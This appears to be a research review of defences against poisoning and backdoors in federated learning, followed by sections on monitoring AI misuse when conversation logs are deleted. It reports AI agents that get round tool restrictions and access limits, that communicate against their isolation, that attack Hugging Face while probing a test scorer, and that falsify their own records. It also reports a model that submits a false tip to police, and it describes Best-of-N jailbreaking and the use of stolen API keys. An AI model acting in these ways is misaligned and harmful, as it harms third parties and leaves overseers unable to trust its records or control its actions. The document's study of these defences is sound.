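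In a simulation with 1,000 clients split into 27 subgroups, the server detected every attack near the end of training in most scenarios, with no false alarms. The protocol also takes less computation than ordinary secure aggregation, because clients share masks mainly within a subgroup of about 37 instead of with all 999 others.

Leaving out a subgroup discards about 36 honest updates along with the poisoned one, and the comparison does not show which member was responsible. When attackers outnumbered the subgroups, training stalled because the server was rejecting most subgroups. Problems can begin with fewer attackers, since 27 attackers placed at random would on average land in about 17 of the 27 subgroups. Using subgroups also weakens privacy, because a sum over 37 clients hides each person less well than a sum over 1,000. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of digits revealed so that,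 by their analysis, the subgroup sums leak no more about a client than the finished model does.

The protocol catches only attackers who enlarge their updates. Based on preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume that every successful backdoor requires an enlarged update, but later results for rare inputs contradict this.

### Proving that an update is small enough

RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, checks every client separately. Each client sends a cryptographic commitment to its masked update, which prevents it from changing the update later. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within a limit on its length, or on the size of each value in it. The proof lets the server verify this without learning anything else about the update. The server rejects any update whose proof fails and flags the client that sent it, which restores some ability to trace attackers.

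The server therefore learns the sum and that each accepted update was within the limit. It may also learn the length of each update. Honest updates get shorter as training progresses, so Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report their updates' lengths and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. They consider the loss of privacy marginal and note that other protocols can estimate the median privately.

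They tested the limit against backdoors in models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Without a limit, one client could insert a backdoor in a single round by greatly enlarging its update. With a suitable limit, this single-round attack failed for every strategy they tried. They then gave the attacker control of one client in every round, out of 30 clients for the digits and 40 for the photographs. If the backdoor targeted common images, it worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. If it targeted rare images, such as an unusual way of writing a 7, it worked 50% of the time after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs.

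Rare inputs are vulnerable because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model. A limit strict enough to stop these backdoors would also stop the model from learning from honest clients with unusual data. Differential privacy (DP) creates the same difficulty for small groups. The server may be unable to tell from the updates alone whether they come from honest speakers of a rare dialect or from a slow attack.

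In practice, an attacker would struggle to get a compromised client into every round. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that this would require compromising more than 1% of all clients, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. The limit does not stop the most persistent attackers, but it is still valuable because it forces them to compromise many devices instead of one.

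The proofs are expensive, however. This table compares RoFL with ordinary secure aggregation for 48 clients. It uses the cheaper version of RoFL, which limits each value in the update and checks a random sample of the values:

| Task | Parameters | Time per round: ordinary | Time per round: RoFL | Increase in data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 20 s | 24 times |
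| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 s | 38 s | 25 times |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 s | 131 s | 24 times |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 1,114 s | 25 times |

Accuracy fell by at most 1 point. Sampling works because the server chooses which values to check after the client has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the values break the limit, a server that checks about 3,700 values has a one in 100 million chance of missing every violation, however large the model is. An attacker who broke the limit in only a few values could still escape detection, but Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

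Sampling does not reduce the amount of data sent. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client uploads 51 MB per round. The upload grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so each client would upload about 195 GB per round for a model with one billion parameters. RoFL is therefore plausible for a small keyboard model but not for training a whole language model.

### Revealing only totals

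A length check tests each client's update separately, so it can't use the overall pattern of updates. *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can stay under the limit and still plant a backdoor. Some earlier single-server schemes allowed comparisons by revealing the distance between every pair of updates, but distances also leak information about the updates. In the three-client example, a server that secretly controlled client 1 would know that client's update was 2. From the distances of 1, 38 and 37, it could then narrow the other two updates to either 3 and 40 or 1 and −36. Distances reveal less about updates with thousands of values, but they can still help a server reconstruct them.

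PriRoAgg reveals only totals across all the clients, such as how many of them want to increase a given parameter. Some existing backdoor defences need only such counts. The clients hold encoded pieces of each other's updates and help to check each other's proofs, so phones have to do more work than in ordinary secure aggregation. The totals also do not identify the client behind an attack. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, could in principle let a single server make almost any comparison. But Hou and colleagues put the computation required at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of unencrypted training, in systems that handled only simple logistic regression models.

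### Splitting updates between servers

Clients can also split their updates between two servers, as with the group labels. The servers then calculate the distances between updates together, and neither sees a complete update. This moves most of the work from the clients to the servers and allows methods such as Krum, which can catch poisoned updates of normal length if they point in an unusual direction.

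Checking updates without seeing them individually can be slow. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* that a private version of the FLAME defence took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for a single round with 32 clients and a standard image network. Their own system, ABBR, first compresses each update by random projection, which roughly preserves distances. The number of values the servers compare then depends on the number of clients and the error they accept, but not on the size of the model. Because the distances are approximate, some poisoned updates may get through, so ABBR also clips the updates it accepts. It assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients.

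Privacy in these systems depends on the servers not sharing what they receive. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers.

Some published designs can expose clients' updates even when the servers do not collude. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found this flaw in ShieldFL, a two-server scheme that encrypts updates and compares their directions. ShieldFL hides the updates with random noise during the comparison, but adds the same noise to all of them. If the updates are 2, 3 and 40 and the noise is 50, the masked values are 52, 53 and 90. Anyone who sees these values and knows that the first update is 2 can subtract to find the noise, and then the other two updates, so one dishonest client is enough to expose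 every client's update.

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in another two-server scheme, LSFL. One server receives half of each client's update and the difference between the other half and a common average. If one client reveals its other half to that server, the server can work out the average and then every client's update. Wu and colleagues attribute the leaks in both ShieldFL and LSFL to comparing every update with one shared baseline. This comparison exposes outliers, but it also links the honest updates to each other, so learning one can reveal the rest.

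Both papers offer replacements. DSFL compares groups of clients and adds only 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 MB per round. But the attackers it models send random noise or train on wrong labels, so its results are weaker evidence than a test against carefully disguised backdoors would be. Wu and colleagues' scheme protects updates even if one server is malicious, as long as the two servers do not collude. But a malicious server could still falsify the result, and clients have to trust a separate key centre to issue encryption keys.

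### Checking the server's work

A server that filters updates could discard honest clients' updates and blame the filter. In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use two or more servers and let clients verify that the servers applied the agreed filter correctly. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude. The system supports Krum, trimmed means and several other methods, and runs up to 10 times faster than ELSA and 100 times faster than Prio, two earlier systems that split trust between servers.

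Much of the speed comes from multiplying intermediate results by a shared random number and then decrypting them. With a multiplier of 7, for example, updates of 2, 3 and 40 would become 14, 21 and 280. This preserves their order, so the servers can filter them without slow encrypted calculations, but it also preserves their ratios. ShieldFL failed because all its updates shared one mask, so outside cryptographers should check whether a server working with one dishonest client could recover this multiplier.

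*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-server system in which anyone can check the filtering. The server publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it compared the updates' directions, excluded the outliers and averaged the rest as agreed. Generating and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale tested, and poisoning lowered accuracy by less than 4% on average. The proofs hide individual updates from the public and other clients, but the server sees every update in full. The design would suit hospitals that trust the server with their updates and want to check its calculations. It would not help keyboard users who want to hide their updates from the company running the server.

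## Does privacy noise make a model easier or harder to attack?

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record, including a poisoned one, can change a model, so it can weaken an attack even if nobody has detected it. This protection decreases as attackers control more records, and noise that clients add to their own updates can hide poisoned updates from the server. Adversarial examples target the finished model, and its vulnerability to them seems to depend more on the training settings than on the amount of noise.

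### How many poisoned records can DP withstand?

Suppose an attacker adds k poisoned records to a training set. One record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, and k records by at most e^(kε) (with δ = 0), so

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with } k \text{ poisoned records}] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without them}]$$

The outcome might be a face recogniser that admits anybody wearing a certain pair of glasses. The table uses an assumed 1% chance that training on clean data would produce such a model.

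| Poisoned records | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest chance of the backdoor | Factor at ε = 1 | Highest chance of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 55 | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% | about 22,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 148 | 100% | over 10²¹ | 100% |

At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise the chance of a backdoor to at most 2.7%. At ε = 1, the same ten records could make the backdoor certain, so the guarantee gives no protection against them. At ε = 10, which many developers accept for neural networks, a single poisoned record could make it certain.

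The calculation also depends on what counts as a record. If the guarantee covers single images, an attacker who supplies 500 images has k = 500. If the server clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the total, k is the number of malicious clients, however many images they hold. In both cases, the formula holds only if the clipping and noise also apply to the attacker's records. When clients add the noise themselves, an attacker who controls the device can skip that step, so the formula's limit on the damage no longer holds.

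### DP as a defence in practice

Real attacks often achieve much less than this worst case. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. When the server clipped all updates to a maximum length of 3, the attack largely failed and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but adding a little random noise weakened it while reducing accuracy only slightly.

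Sun and colleagues chose the noise to stop attacks and did not aim for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tested whether enough noise for real privacy would also work. They compared two arrangements. In local DP, each client adds noise during its own training, which protects each of its records. In central DP, the server clips the updates and adds noise to the total, which protects each client's whole contribution. The table shows how often a backdoor from one attacker worked in a digit classifier with 2,400 participants:

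| Defence | Backdoor success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Clipping only | 37% |
| Clipping and a little noise, as in Sun and colleagues' test | 16% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% |

Both kinds of DP lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. But with local DP, if the attacker didn't add noise and only the honest clients did, the backdoor could work better than with no DP.

An earlier word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues was less encouraging. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With weaker settings, the attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did because the poisoned updates were unusually large. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that clipping provides much of the protection.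 A developer can clip updates without adding enough noise to make the model private.

Researchers have also tried to prove that DP protects against backdoors. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Xie and colleagues with certified guarantees for federated learning in 2023, but it disputes the general view that DP makes federated learning safer.

### When noise hides the attacker

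Many defences look for outliers, such as the 40 in the earlier example, where the updates were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40. But if every client first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20, the honest updates could easily become −20 or 30, and 40 would no longer look unusual. Li and colleagues measured this effect on real updates. Without DP, the malicious updates pointed in noticeably similar directions, which made them detectable, but with DP noise, all the updates pointed in almost unrelated directions.

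Li and colleagues then tested six published defences on three image datasets and one dataset of tweets. Each round used 30 of the 120 clients, and six of those 30 were malicious. Honest clients trained with DP-SGD on their own devices, at ε = 5 for handwritten digits and tweets and ε = 20 for the two harder image datasets. One group of attackers added the same noise as the honest clients, and another added none. Li and colleagues also designed an attack called RING to look like the first group's attack and be as powerful as the second's.

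A low success rate does not prove that a defence has found the attackers, because it may simply be throwing away most updates. Li and colleagues therefore measured the retention rate, the share of updates that remain after filtering, separately for malicious and honest clients. A defence that works well keeps few malicious updates and most honest ones. In this table for handwritten digits, the brackets give the retention rates for malicious and then honest updates:

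| Defence | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% (100, 100) | 11% (4, 100) | 100% (100, 99) |
| Flame | 69% (37, 59) | 11% (2, 70) | 100% (92, 44) |
| Krum | 77% (36, 57) | 100% (98, 42) | 100% (97, 42) |
| FreqFed | 12% (7, 69) | 100% (98, 42) | 100% (85, 46) |
| MESAS | 80% (88, 78) | 100% (89, 95) | 98% (79, 84) |
| FLShield | 82% (37, 40) | 92% (45, 44) | 100% (40, 38) |

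The hiding effect was clearest with DeepSight, which removed 96% of the malicious updates when the attackers skipped the noise but none when they added it. Krum and FreqFed caught more of the noisy malicious updates than the noise-free ones, so noise does not hide poisoning from every defence. RING, however, defeated all six defences in this test. Across all the datasets and defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it.

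The first row seems to contradict Naseri and colleagues, since DP alone did little to stop the attackers who complied with it. The number of attackers probably explains much of the difference. The same attack succeeded only 41% of the time with two malicious clients per round instead of six. This fits the group-privacy formula, in which each extra attacker weakens the protection.

RING also needs many attackers. It succeeded 81% to 98% of the time on two image datasets when the server selected clients at random and 10% of clients were malicious. At 5%, the attack was weaker and less consistent. Even 5% is far above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a realistic maximum for a large deployment, so these results matter most for small federations, such as a group of hospitals.

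Li and colleagues found no countermeasure without a significant drawback. Discarding updates at random reduced the model's accuracy more than it weakened the attack. A strict deadline could exclude the malicious clients, which need extra time to coordinate, but only if all honest clients have similar devices and connections. Otherwise, it would also exclude people with slow phones and could make the model less accurate for them. Adding strong noise at the server cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

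Weakening the privacy protection doesn't reliably stop attacks either. At ε = 10, there was less noise to hide the RING attack, and its success rate on the digits fell to between 11% and 14% against Krum, Flame and FreqFed. But attackers who didn't add the noise still succeeded almost every time against Krum and FreqFed.

Some attacks reduce a model's overall accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, found that malicious clients could greatly reduce accuracy under local DP, even when the server used defences such as Krum and trimmed means.

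### The privacy-robustness-utility trilemma

Some of this conflict is unavoidable if clients do not trust the server. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower limit on the error of any method that protects clients' data from the server and tolerates malicious clients.

In their theorem, n clients hold m records each, and up to f of the clients may send anything they like. The server follows the rules but may try to learn about individual records, so each honest client's messages must satisfy DP. The task is to estimate the average of the honest clients' records, each of which is a list of d numbers. The error ϱ, which measures how much worse the answer is than the best possible one, is then at least

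$$\varrho = \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{fG^2}{n}\right)$$

Ω̃ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and G measures how much the honest clients' data differ. The first term is the error from privacy alone. The last is the error from tolerating malicious clients, who can hide among honest clients with unusual data. The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy with tolerance of malicious clients.

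Halving ε makes the first two terms four times as large, and doubling the number of malicious clients doubles the last two terms. More records per client reduce the first two terms but not the last.

The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the method is fairly accurate. It also limits δ and requires ε to be no more than 1/(4√(2n ln(m+1))). For 100 clients with 1,000 records each, that limit is about 0.007, a much stricter privacy setting than developers normally use. However, Allouah and colleagues prove separately that the middle term holds for any ε below 1.

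The middle term can be very small. It equals the first term, which comes from privacy alone, multiplied by f/d. With ten malicious clients and a million parameters, that makes it one hundred-thousandth of the first term. Allouah and colleagues designed a method that matches the lower limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, for a class of problems with smooth, strongly convex losses. Neural networks are generally outside that class.

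One defense averages the n − f client updates that agree most closely with each other, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. With ten malicious clients among 100, the server might have to compare 17 trillion subsets, so the method is impractical at that scale. Methods that need less computation, such as taking the median of each parameter, have weaker guarantees, because the extra error they allow grows with the size of the model.

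A trusted intermediary can inspect the exact updates, remove suspicious ones and then add noise once. Suppose 100 clients each send an update with a maximum length of 1. If every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the intermediary instead adds that noise once to the sum, the standard deviation in the average is 0.01.

Allouah and colleagues cite proofs from 2022 that privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trusted and only the published result needs protection. Both then require that a few records cannot change the result much. RING also can't pass as client noise in this setting, because clients add none.

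Clients may not have to trust a company to filter their updates and add the noise. A trusted execution environment, like the ones Gboard uses, could in principle do both without showing the updates to the operator.

### Are private models more vulnerable to altered inputs?

An attacker can also alter the inputs to a finished model. DP offers no guarantee against these adversarial examples, because it only limits the effect of changing a training record.

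Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that private models could be much more fragile than non-private ones. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits without DP and with DP at ε below 5. They attacked both models by repeatedly changing each image slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error. They also tested ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog.

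| Test images | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% | 96.5% | 2.6 points |
| Attack changes each pixel by up to 10% of its range | 80.4% | 60.9% | 19.5 |
| Attack changes each pixel by up to 20% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.8 |
| Common corruptions, average | 90.7% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| Altered brightness | 96.7% | 27.6% | 69.1 |

The last two rows matter even without an attack, because poor lighting or a bad camera can cause similar changes. In another test, more privacy noise widened the gap under attack. But Tursynbek and colleagues used one learning rate for all their digit models, so poorly chosen settings may explain part of the difference.

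In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) report that a few of their private models seemed more robust than ordinary ones, but that this may be an illusion caused by gradient masking. Most attacks use the model's gradients to decide how to change an image. If private training makes those gradients misleading, the attack fails even though a small harmful change still exists.

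In Boenisch and colleagues' tests on one network, attacks on some very noisy models stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success, a warning sign of gradient masking. They then used an attack that needs the model's answers but not its gradients, and concluded that the private models were not more robust. On a second network, the ordinary model resisted the gradient-based attack better than every private version. Gradient masking suggests that some private models are more fragile than they look, so it does not explain away the fragility that Tursynbek and colleagues found.

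### How much depends on the settings

The case that the settings are responsible is stronger. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, point out that a developer can change the clipping limit and the learning rate without changing ε. They took an image model pretrained on public photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10 photographs. They tuned some models for ordinary accuracy and others for accuracy under attack. They also tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images with the correct labels.

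The table shows accuracy with differential privacy (DP) at ε = 2 and without DP. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

| How the model was trained | Unaltered images: DP | Unaltered images: no DP | Under attack: DP | Under attack: no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for ordinary accuracy | 92.9% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| Tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 94.3% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
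| Adversarial training | 90.5% | 93.4% | 75.6% | 83.1% |

Models with the same privacy guarantee could be right 69% of the time under attack or almost never, depending on the settings, so private training does not have to make a model fragile. The private model did better than the ordinary one only when neither model had adversarial training. When both had it, the ordinary model was 7 points more accurate under attack, but the two were about equal against an attack that had to keep the total change to the image small.

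Boenisch and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training without DP makes membership inference attacks easier. Giving up DP to gain those 7 points may therefore expose people more than ordinary training would.

The private model's advantage in the second row probably comes from clipping. Bu and Zhang analyse a simple classifier for two classes, one more varied than the other. In ordinary training, the more varied class has larger gradients and pushes the decision boundary towards the position that gives the best ordinary accuracy. Tight clipping gives every example the same influence, which can leave the boundary in a position that better resists attack. In their experiments, accuracy under attack rose slightly as the noise fell, from 68.9% at ε = 2 to 71.1% at ε = 8. Models trained with clipping but no noise could also be at least as robust as ordinary ones, so a developer may be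 able to get the benefit without any privacy noise.

These results may not extend to networks in which every layer learns from private data. Bu and Zhang trained two such networks to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, without tuning them carefully for robustness. When an attacker could change each pixel by 2 steps out of 255, no model, private or ordinary, was right more than about 10% of the time. The attacks in their main comparisons also relied on gradients, so a gradient-free test would make the results more convincing.

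### How noise could make a network fragile

Xu and Chen offer a theory of how the noise itself could do harm. In their small two-layer network, the loss under attack is, with high probability, at most the limit on ordinary loss plus

$$c\left(\frac{TC}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{m}+\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_0\right)\bar\zeta\,d^{\,1-1/p}$$

As before, T is the number of training steps, C is the clipping limit, σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise, m is the number of neurons for each class and d is the number of values in an image patch. σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting parameters. The attacker can make a change of size ζ̄, and p determines how that size is measured. c is an unspecified constant.

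The middle term comes from the privacy noise. Each training step adds random amounts to the network's parameters. These partly cancel, but their total still tends to grow with √T, and larger parameters amplify small changes in the input. Since σₙ must also grow with √T to keep the same privacy budget, the middle term grows in proportion to T.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that noise makes a network fragile. On artificial data, Xu and Chen found that private training made some subgroups more vulnerable to attack. They also trained private models on real images at ε = 3 but did not compare them with ordinary models in that test, so those results don't show how much DP contributed.

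The real images do show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Xu and Chen shrank handwritten digits by adding blank borders. When the borders reached 62% on their scale, accuracy without an attack fell only from 97% to 94%, but accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 20%.

Bu and Zhang found a similar problem when they varied the learning rate of a private model at ε = 2. The rate that gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 92.7%, gave only 27% under a mild attack. A rate 32 times lower reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 89.5% but raised accuracy under attack to 81%. Developers usually tune private models only for accuracy on unaltered images, so they could choose one of the versions most vulnerable to attack.

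Tuning for robustness may affect fairness. Bu and Zhang recommend a small clipping limit and a large learning rate. But in Xu, Du and Wu's experiment, a low clipping limit caused most of the lost accuracy on the rare 8s, and a higher learning rate cannot correct the direction of the updates. Bu and Zhang did not report accuracy by group in these comparisons, so a developer who adopts their settings should check whether they reduce accuracy for small groups.

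## What does monitoring miss when conversations are not kept?

A provider that checks each request on arrival and then deletes it can block a request that looks harmful on its own. But the provider cannot connect that request with others, review it after an incident, or search for cases the check missed. Recent incidents show that all three abilities matter, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much misuse gets through without them.

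### Three uses of logs

Providers use logs to detect patterns across requests and accounts, to investigate incidents, and to test whether their monitors work. Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves part of each use intact:

| Use of logs | What still works under ZDR | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting patterns | Checking everything inside one request, and counting requests and refusals | Links between the contents of separate conversations or accounts |
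| Investigating an incident | Billing records, and any logs that the customer or victim kept | What the user asked and what the model did |
| Testing monitors | Trying invented requests, or comparing two checks on live traffic before deletion | Searching old traffic for missed cases |

Most models have no memory between requests, so an app usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. A check of the fiftieth request can therefore cover the previous 49 messages, even if no conversations are kept. But it misses patterns that span separate conversations, and an attacker can start a new conversation at any time.

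### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a misuser is 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request, and the provider acts only when the evidence favours misuse by at least 100 to 1. If the requests are independent, their ratios multiply, so n requests give a ratio of 1.3ⁿ. The ratio is about 86 after seventeen requests and 112 after eighteen, which is enough to act. If the monitor retains nothing from one request to the next, the ratio stays at 1.3 however many requests the user sends.

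Eighteen requests is the best case, because it assumes that every request counts against the user. Suppose instead that this kind of request makes up 13% of a misuser's traffic and 10% of an ordinary user's. Each request of any other kind then counts slightly in the user's favour, with a ratio of 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97. A typical misuser would have to send about 1,000 requests in total before the combined ratio reached 100.

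Requests are also rarely independent. A security engineer who spends a day testing one program may send 18 suspicious requests for a single innocent reason. If those requests provide only five independent pieces of evidence, the true ratio is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and a monitor that multiplies the ratios for all 18 will wrongly flag the engineer.

Even with independent requests, a threshold ratio of 100 can produce many false alarms when misuse is rare. Up to 1% of ordinary users would eventually reach it by chance. If 100 of a million users are misusers, that could mean about 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 real cases. Raising the threshold ratio to a million would reduce the expected number of false alarms to one at most, but reaching it would take 53 matching requests instead of 18, which requires a longer record.

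A provider could delete the text and keep only a running score for each account. The score would accumulate evidence, but reviewers would have no text to read when they had to separate the 100 misusers from the 10,000 other people. The score could also miss requests that matter only in combination. OpenAI's head of product policy gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

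### What providers have seen

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that kept even a short record of conversations could notice the run of near-identical refusals and stop the attempt early.

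The most direct evidence for looking across requests comes from attacks that use stolen credentials. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's report, attackers have used compromised accounts or API keys (secret codes that give a customer's software access to the model) against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. In such cases, ZDR hides the attacker's conversations, even though it was meant to protect the customer under attack.

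Anthropic describes longer operations in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a lone activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

Blending misuse with ordinary traffic works well against statistical monitoring. In the 13% and 10% example, if a thief sends only a tenth of the requests on a key, the suspicious kind of request rises from 10% to 10.3% of the traffic. The monitor then needs about 93,000 requests to reach a ratio of 100, compared with 1,000 for a misuser acting alone. The provider may have better clues, such as a sudden change of location or working hours, and it can keep connection records without keeping conversations.

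The same report describes a group that targeted about 50 organisations. The group ran several lines of work in parallel, with a lead AI agent dividing tasks among other agents. It saved target lists and stolen credentials so that each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. The attackers therefore kept a history of their campaign that a provider would not have had under zero data retention (ZDR).

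Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody intends any harm. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reports that in its own testing and use, Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Customers' agents could do similar things, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a new monitoring system for ZDR customers looks for such behavior.

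These accounts show that attackers steal keys and spread their work over many sessions. They are weaker evidence that only cross-request monitoring could have caught these attackers, since a long campaign may include requests that any good check would flag individually. The threat report's cases also involve Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, so nearly all of this evidence comes from models that the 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos does not cover.

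Outsiders can check some of the details. Anthropic published technical traces, such as attackers' network addresses, that other companies can look for in their own logs, and it notes that Microsoft separately described one group's methods in July. Without the conversations themselves, or at least counts of what each kind of monitoring caught, outsiders cannot check the claim that several attacks were visible only across multiple requests.

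The claim still deserves some weight for two reasons. Axios reported that Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular with customers and a risk to its business, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the need for the rule. OpenAI also agreed that some risks emerge only over multiple interactions, even though it was promoting a way to preserve zero data retention.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

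In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

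OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also identified an agent that coordinated much of the work. The investigators needed more than one transcript to establish that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it.

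The records did not capture all of the agents' communication, and there was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record, making it look as though it had run a different command. Redwood Research adds that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both matters were outside the investigation's scope.

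The dates suggest how short a 30-day window can be for an investigation. This one focused on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts when the researchers returned on 15 and 16 August. Automatic deletion after 30 days would have removed that week's records before then, by 12 August. The rule did not apply here because these were OpenAI's own tests, and a company that knows about an incident can exempt the records from deletion.

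### The false police tip

A smaller incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

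Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them on 7 October. They then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable.

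Monitoring would probably have missed this case if transcripts had been kept for only 30 days, though this is an inference, because Anthropic's 30-day rule does not cover its own tests or Haiku 4.5. Under such a rule, the transcript would have been deleted on 17 August, 42 days before anyone found it, unless an automated check had flagged it first. The police would still have had the message, but they probably could not have known that an AI model wrote it.

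The case provides little evidence about patterns across requests, because the model's false statement was visible in a single transcript. A good check on the same day could have caught it. There was no such check, so catching it depended on long retention.

### Finding out what the monitors missed

Old records also let a provider repeat a search with better methods. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. In August, while assembling material for METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

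Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, those from the January incident would have been gone by early March.

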